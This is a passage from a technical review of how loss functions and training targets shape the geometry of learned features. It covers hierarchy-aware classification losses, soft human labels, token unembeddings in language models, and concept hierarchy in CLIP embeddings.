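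These gains are weak evidence about the plain network's features. When a network gives almost all the probability to cat, the reordering puts dog second because the tree places dog nearest to cat, and it would do so even if the features had collapsed completely. A network can therefore score well on the top five or twenty classes without features that reflect the tree, and a poor score doesn't show that its features lost that structure.

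The plain network's mistakes are better evidence. Their average severity on CIFAR-100 was 2.35, compared with about 3.3 for the wrong classes in its top twenty. When the network was wrong, it usually chose a class fairly close to the right one, even though it had no tree in training or testing.

### Building the tree into the features

Zeng and colleagues acted on the distances between features directly. They added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between two sets of distances:

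L = L_CE − λ corr(t, ρ)

Here t is the number of levels from two classes up to their common ancestor, ρ is the Euclidean distance between their class means, corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and λ is 1. The network computes the means afresh for each batch of images. The results on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | Correlation with the tree | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
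| Cross-entropy | 0.244 | 76.8 |
| HXE | 0.254 | 76.6 |
| Soft targets | 0.560 | 76.8 |
| Cross-entropy with the added term | 0.842 | 77.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that targets shape the geometry, and like AligNet it shows that a network can learn relations between classes without losing accuracy. It also shows a difference between the two methods Bertinetto and colleagues proposed. HXE barely changed the distances, probably because its loss reaches zero when the correct class has probability 1, whatever the order of the wrong classes. Soft targets, by contrast, specify that order even at the optimum.

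Pulling related classes together into a more tree-like arrangement helps a network recognise the group but makes its members harder to tell apart. Zeng and colleagues trained networks on 60 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then showed them one example of each of the other 40. The added term lowered accuracy on the new classes from 28.1 to 25.7 percent but raised accuracy on the 20 superclasses, which needed no new examples, from 42.9 to 44.6 percent.

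*Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) tries to avoid this by giving every node of the tree its own axis, orthogonal to all the others. A cat's features should lie along the "animal" and "cat" axes, and a dog's along "animal" and "dog". The angles between classes can therefore differ even though the axes are all orthogonal. If cat and dog each have a component of 1 on the shared axis and 2 on their own, the cosine between them is 0.2, while cat and truck, which share no axis, have a cosine of 0. The network picks the class whose own axis and ancestors' axes together capture the most of the feature vector.

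They compared the method with cross-entropy on three datasets, including FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 types of aircraft. Each cell gives cross-entropy first and Hier-COS second:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Severity per mistake | Average severity of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 79.57 / 81.75 | 2.09 / 2.09 | 2.10 / 1.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.77 / 77.79 | 2.33 / 2.21 | 2.25 / 1.09 |
| iNaturalist'19, ResNet-50 | 70.86 / 71.15 | 2.23 / 2.06 | 1.95 / 1.13 |
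| iNaturalist'19, pretrained vision transformer | 78.39 / 80.81 | 1.72 / 1.73 | 1.38 / 0.97 |

The large gains were in the top five predictions. On CIFAR-100, reordering a plain network's predictions did almost as well. The mistakes became only slightly milder, or no milder.

In the last row, Sani and Anand kept the transformer's features frozen and trained only a small module on top. A module that can recognise a class can also learn that class's position in the tree, so its success does not show that the features already contained the relations between classes.

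### Adding up probabilities along the tree

The most recent of these methods is Hierarchy-Aware Cross-Entropy (HACE), which Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, describe as a replacement for the standard loss. The network has an output for every node of the tree, and the probability of a node includes that of everything below it. The target also spreads upward. A parameter d gives the correct class a share d, its parent d(1 − d), and so on, with the remainder at the root. With d = 0.6, a cat photograph has a target of 0.6 for cat, 0.24 for animal and 0.16 for the root. The root always has probability 1, so the loss is

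L = −0.6 log p(cat) − 0.24 log p(animal)

If we split p(cat) into steps, this becomes a weight of 0.6 on choosing cat among the animals and 0.84 on choosing "animal". Apart from the extra outputs, HACE is therefore close to HXE with different weights, and its loss also reaches zero when the correct class has probability 1.

Chan and colleagues trained six kinds of network from random weights on CIFAR-100, FGVC-Aircraft and NABirds. HACE was more accurate than cross-entropy in 15 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, and its average gain over all 18 was 4.66 points. The gain averaged 1.1 points on CIFAR-100, and the largest single gain was 20 points, for a ConvNeXt network on NABirds. The comparison favours HACE slightly, because each figure is the best of six runs for HACE and the best of four for cross-entropy.

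A comparison with other losses on NABirds suggests that much of the gain has little to do with the tree. These are the accuracies of the three ResNets, in percent:

| Loss | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.94 | 71.01 | 59.07 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 66.57 | 72.15 | 71.47 |
| Soft targets, β = 10 | 67.04 | 71.01 | 70.41 |
| HXE, α = 0.5 | 65.98 | 70.62 | 69.57 |
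| HACE | 67.93 | 69.44 | 67.90 |
| HACE with uniform smoothing | 70.81 | 73.02 | 73.15 |

Uniform smoothing doesn't encode which birds are related, yet it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 points and beat HACE alone on two of the three networks. Adding HACE to smoothing raised accuracy by another 0.9 to 4.2 points on these networks but lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 23.1 to 17.5 percent.

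Chan and colleagues also trained only a final layer on frozen DINOv2 features. HACE still raised accuracy from 53.9 to 59.0 percent on FGVC-Aircraft and from 83.5 to 85.0 percent on NABirds. A better loss can therefore improve accuracy without restoring anything to the features.

### When the tree disagrees with the images

All these methods treat the supplied tree as correct, but a tree can group classes that don't look alike. CIFAR-100's tree separates large from medium-sized mammals, though an animal's size is often unclear from a photograph. It also puts dolphins with beavers and sharks with other fish, so a network that places dolphins near sharks is penalized, even though the two look alike.

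Bertinetto and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the nodes of their trees and training again. Networks trained and measured on the shuffled tree made far more severe mistakes than those trained and measured on the real one. Targets evidently work much better when they match the visual similarities between classes. With several settings, though, top-1 error was lower with the shuffled tree. Bertinetto and colleagues suspect that a tree that reflects visual similarity stops the network from exploiting brittle shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that the real tree places the classes that are hardest to tell apart close together.

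When the images are easy to classify, a network can be trained to match even an arbitrary tree of classes. Zeng and colleagues grouped the MNIST digits into odd and even, a distinction with no visual basis. Their added term raised the correlation with this tree from 0.11 to 0.9996, and accuracy rose slightly, from 99.05 to 99.28 percent. A close match to a supplied tree is therefore no evidence that the network has found a natural relation between the classes.

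### Labels from people who disagree

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) took their soft targets from people instead of a tree. They collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and used the share of votes for each class as the target. An unclear photograph of a cat might get a quarter of its votes for dog, while a clear one gets none. Unlike the tree-based targets, these differ between images of the same class, so training on them also pushes the network to keep some of the variation within classes.

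Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on these targets and, for comparison, on one-hot labels for the same images. Each network learned from 9,000 images at a time. They tested the networks on the 50,000 images of the usual CIFAR-10 training set. Average accuracy was 83.5 percent with one-hot labels and 84.5 percent with these targets, and the loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On ImageNet photographs of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent and the loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. They report that the benefit came from the pattern of human uncertainty, and that other kinds of soft labels did not explain it.

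The networks' second guesses also improved, by about 5 percent on average. The targets included the likely alternatives for every image, so such a modest gain suggests that networks trained on one-hot labels had already learned many of those alternatives from the photographs.

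## Language models: the same loss with ambiguous targets

A language model ends in a softmax layer, as an image classifier does. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its input is the text so far, called the context. Its class weight vectors are called unembeddings. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss, yet related tokens often end up with similar unembeddings.

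Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the conditions for neural collapse that language modelling breaks. Three of the differences from image classification matter most here:

- Several tokens can follow the same context. Over half the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma comes next in only three quarters of them.
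- Some tokens are far more common than others. The average token in TinyStories occurs about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- There are usually more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, and both have far fewer features.

### Factoring the log-probabilities

Ambiguity changes what the loss asks for. Let p_cj be the share of times that token c follows context j in the training data, q_cj the probability that the model gives it, and π_j the share of training examples with context j. The average loss is

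L = −Σ_j π_j Σ_c p_cj log q_cj

As with the blurry photographs of shirts, the one-hot labels for each context average to a soft target, and the loss is lowest when q_cj = p_cj. If no probability is zero, the softmax produces these values exactly when each logit equals log p_cj plus a constant for the context. Subtracting the average over all tokens removes the constant. In a model without biases, this leaves

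(w_c − w̄) · h_j = log p_cj − (average of log p_kj over all tokens k)

where w̄ is the average class weight vector. The right-hand side is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each context. With V tokens, V − 1 dimensions are always enough to match it exactly, so the centred weights and the features factor the centred log-probabilities of the data.

If cat and dog have identical rows, w_cat − w_dog has a dot product of zero with every feature vector. When the features span the whole space, the two weight vectors must be the same. When they don't, a light penalty on the squared lengths of weights and features removes any difference in the unused directions. For the factorisation with the lowest such penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives

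‖w_a − w_b‖² ≤ √2 × (distance between the rows of a and b)

so tokens with similar rows have similar vectors.

### Four tokens and two contexts

Suppose the vocabulary contains only cat, dog, car and truck, and the training data contain two equally common contexts. These are the probabilities of each token:

| Token | "The vet examined the" | "The mechanic repaired the" | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
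| Cat | 0.45 | 0.05 | (1.10, −1.10) |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.05 | (1.10, −1.10) |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.45 | (−1.10, 1.10) |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.45 | (−1.10, 1.10) |

The logarithms of 0.45 and 0.05 are about −0.80 and −3.00. Subtracting their average, −1.90, gives centred logits of 1.10 and −1.10. One dimension is enough to produce these logits, for example with weights of 0.88 for cat and dog and −0.88 for car and truck, and features of 1.25 for the vet context and −1.25 for the mechanic context. The cosine between the weights is 1 for cat and dog and −1 for cat and truck.

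Other arrangements can give the same probabilities and therefore the same loss. For example, the four weight vectors could form a regular simplex in three dimensions, with the vet features pointing midway between cat and dog. But the squared lengths of all the weights and features would then add up to at least 10.8, compared with 6.2 for the one-dimensional solution, so weight decay favours putting cat and dog together.

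A language model has few spare dimensions. If its features span the whole space, the best weight vectors for those features are unique up to a shared shift. When cat and dog have identical rows, swapping their weight vectors doesn't change the loss, so the two vectors must be equal even without a penalty. This holds even if the model has too few dimensions to match all the probabilities.

Now suppose that each of four contexts has its own correct token, with probability 1 − ε, and that the other three tokens have probability ε/3 each. The centred logits are log(3(1 − ε)/ε) times a fixed matrix, whose factors form a regular simplex. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the multiplier from 3.3 to 8.0, and it grows without limit as the targets become one-hot. The loss is the same as in the vet and mechanic example, so the targets, rather than the softmax, must be what forces cat and dog apart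 here.

### Tokens that never follow a context

In real text, most tokens never follow a given context, so their log-probabilities are minus infinity. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case in the free-feature model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the differences between the logits of tokens that follow a context approach the logarithms of their probability ratios, and the gap between these logits and those of all other tokens grows without limit.

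For example, suppose cat follows the vet context twice as often as dog, and car and truck never follow it. Only car and truck follow the mechanic context. In the vet context, the cat logit stays 0.69 above the dog logit, but both keep rising relative to the truck logit. The cosine between w_cat and w_dog tends to 1 despite their different frequencies. In the limit, the angles depend only on which tokens can follow which contexts.

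Zhao and colleagues also proved that one-hot targets give a regular simplex in this limit, and that ambiguous targets can give one too. If there are six contexts, each followed by a different pair of the four tokens, cat shares as many contexts with truck as with dog, and the weight vectors form a regular simplex. The weight vectors show structure between classes only if some pairs of tokens share more contexts than other pairs.

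They tested the theory by training a four-layer transformer on about 400 distinct contexts from TinyStories. The model had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128 dimensions, and they trained it until its loss was almost as low as the data allowed. The angles between its vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. The verbs "go", "eat", "sing", "wear" and "play" had similar weight vectors, and the contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar features. This is good evidence for the theory under its own conditions, but commercial language models are far from those conditions because they have more tokens than dimensions and their training loss never gets that close to the minimum.

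### Too few dimensions and unequal frequencies

A model with too few dimensions has to approximate the matrix. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, suggest which relations the approximation is likely to keep. They built a matrix of which tokens can follow which contexts, centred it and split it into independent directions with a singular value decomposition. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the direction with the largest singular value separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals.

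Networks also learn the large directions first, according to an analysis adapted from one for squared error. A model that keeps only the largest directions should therefore lose fine distinctions before broad ones. Keeping the largest directions would give the best approximation under squared error, but it is only a reasonable guess that the same holds for cross-entropy.

Unequal frequencies can hide relations in meaning. Suppose cat and truck are common, and lynx and forklift are rare:

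| Token | Probability in the vet context | Probability in the mechanic context |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Truck | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Lynx | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Forklift | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Under light, equal penalties, the weight vectors for lynx and forklift have a cosine of 0.36, while those for lynx and cat have a cosine of −0.34. Lynx and forklift are similar mainly because both are rare and so have low logits everywhere. A bias for each token could account for its overall frequency and let the vectors for lynx and cat point the same way, but many language models have no biases in the final layer. Centring the weight vectors does not help, because it subtracts the same vector from all of them.

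Two unembeddings may therefore have a high cosine because their tokens are both rare, rather than because the tokens have similar meanings. Another reason for caution about these cosines is that the unembeddings can be shifted or stretched without changing any probability.

### Contexts that never repeat

The derivation so far relies on contexts that occur many times with different continuations, but long contexts rarely do. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that most targets in long-context training are therefore one-hot, and under the free-feature model such targets should erase any similarity between contexts.

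They tested this on small artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique ID, a colour word and a shape word, and has one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Although no input has two labels, by epoch 30 the features of red circles were more similar to those of red squares than to those of blue squares. By epoch 10,000, this pattern had weakened and the features had moved toward a regular simplex. Larger models showed both stages more clearly.

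Two more complex languages gave similar results, although some of the early structure remained at the end. In a language with nested phrases, this remaining structure was strongest in models with 8 or 16 dimensions. There were 16 labels, so the models with 8 dimensions had too few dimensions to form a regular simplex.

The early stage resembles what Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found when they gave each CIFAR-10 class two random labels. A large language model may never reach the later stage, because it typically sees most of its text only once or a few times. On new text, the model does best by predicting the range of tokens that follow similar contexts, so it still has something like a soft target. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to training on fresh data. They also note that the first few tokens of a document form contexts that repeat, and that nobody knows how much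 these contribute.

### How close language models come to collapse

Wu and Papyan trained 230 language models on TinyStories for up to ten epochs each, with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, 64 to 1,024 dimensions and 1 to 12 layers. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in validation loss (R²) that each measure accounts for across 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

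| Measure | In larger or longer-trained models | R² with validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within each token's features | Falls | 0.19 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 |
| Equal angles between class means | Mixed | 0.22 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 |
| Class means parallel to weight vectors | No consistent change | 0.32 |
| Same prediction as the nearest class mean | Usually improves | 0.49 |

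The models did not approach a regular simplex, which would need 29,232 dimensions. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but the variation between pairs grew relative to that average. Wu and Papyan think this may mean similarity became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. However, their measure divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it can also rise because the mean gets close to zero. The average alone is weak evidence that the class means are evenly arranged. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that centred vectors of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/(K−1), however unevenly they are arranged.

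The fall in variation also needs a caveat. For two tokens, Wu and Papyan measured

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2 ‖μ_a − μ_b‖⁴)

where μ is a token's class mean and σ² the average squared distance of its features from that mean. Doubling all the features divides this number by four, although each token's features are as spread out as before relative to the distances between tokens. Class means did become longer in wider and longer-trained models, so part of the apparent collapse may be growth in scale. Abrahao reports that the same measure had produced a false trend in an earlier version of the paper.

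Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance, which do not depend on the scale of the features, in 14 pretrained GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token, with no consistent trend with model size. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 69 percent. These measurements come from one layer before the last, so the shares may differ somewhat in the penultimate-layer features.

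That variation is necessary for good predictions. If every context followed by "cat" had the same features, the model would give them all the same probability of "dog", even though dog is a likely alternative in some and impossible in others. Abrahao proved a lower limit for a choice between two tokens:

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, q̄ is the average probability of one token relative to the other, I is the information the context gives about the choice between them, and R is the largest allowed distance between the two weight vectors. If the probability of cat is 90 percent in half the contexts and 10 percent in the other half, I is 0.37 and D must be at least 1.47/R². The logits in this example require a D of about 4.8/R², so the bound is loose, but it shows that the features cannot collapse to a point if the predictions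 depend on context.

Abrahao also tracked what share of the total variance lay between groups of tokens during training. In Pythia, this share peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps, fell to between 5 and 7 percent, then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. The early peak and decline resemble the results for the artificial languages, but the partial recovery does not. The groups came from clustering the models' own features and only partly matched parts of speech, so this is indirect evidence about relations in meaning.

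### Neighbouring words and similar vectors

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, looked for statistics of the training text that predict which tokens get similar vectors. For the class weight vector of token c, their analysis of gradient descent gives approximately

dw_c/dt ≈ r_c Σ_s P(the previous token is s | the next token is c) e_s

plus smaller terms and terms for the model's own predictions. Here r_c is the frequency of c, and e_s is the vector that the model uses for token s as an input. Tokens that follow the same words are pulled in the same direction. The previous token is a crude stand-in for the whole context, so these statistics are a rough version of the rows in the log-probability matrix. For input vectors, the corresponding statistic is which tokens come next.

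Yao and Xu used arithmetic to test whether similar distributions of answers cause similar input vectors. They trained a small network to add two numbers between 11 and 20, called anchors, to a larger number. In ordinary addition, neighbouring anchors lead to similar distributions of answers, and their input vectors quickly lined up in numerical order. When they chose the larger numbers so that every anchor had the same distribution of answers, the order formed more slowly, because the network could learn it only from which numbers each anchor occurred with.

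In a version with modular arithmetic, both statistics were the same for all anchors. A linear model then gave them all nearly the same direction and failed to learn the task. A network with a nonlinear layer learned the task and put the anchors in order. It did this by using which numbers occurred together for a given answer. Simple co-occurrence therefore explains much of the geometry, but a deeper network can use subtler statistics.

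Yao and Xu then trained models with the Qwen2.5 design for one epoch on each of five parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Similarities between these statistics correlated with similarities between token vectors, most strongly for the most similar pairs. In the mathematics texts, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" occur as denominators, usually followed by "*" or ")", and their input vectors were very similar. The token "/e" is a small but useful control, because it looks as much like "/a" as "/b" does but did not occur in those texts. Its vector was not similar to the others. Since the models trained for only one epoch, the effect does not require the lowest possible loss.

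### Hierarchy in CLIP

Image-text models provide another test of whether a softmax loss can preserve relations. In CLIP, the vector for a caption plays the part of a class weight vector. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, checked whether each broad concept is closer to the concepts under it than to unrelated ones. The vector for "dog", for example, should be closer to "labrador" than to "truck". The table gives the average percentage of unrelated concepts that break this rule for image vectors, using the ImageNet classes and their WordNet hierarchy:

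| Image vectors | Real hierarchy | Shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained CLIP | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

The pixels already contain some of the hierarchy, and training makes it much clearer. The text vectors often broke the rule before training and rarely did afterwards. There is no reason to expect an untrained text encoder to place "labrador" near "dog", so the hierarchy in the text vectors must come from training.

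Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a free-feature model in which the image vectors are fixed and only the text vectors can change. A photograph of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". With a heavy penalty on vector length, the best text vector for "dog" points in the direction of the average image vector for that caption minus a multiple of the average over all images. The images captioned "dog" include labradors and corgis, so the text vector ends up near both. If the image vectors follow the hierarchy by a wide enough margin, the text vectors do too.

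The proof does not explain why images have this hierarchy, and it does not cover joint training of both encoders. It also requires a stronger penalty than seems necessary, since the hierarchy carried over in simulations with much weaker penalties.

In another simulation, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled which images the broader captions were paired with, but kept each caption's frequency the same. The text vectors then broke the hierarchy far more often. Both cases used the same softmax loss, so the relations between the text vectors must have depended on which captions went with which images.
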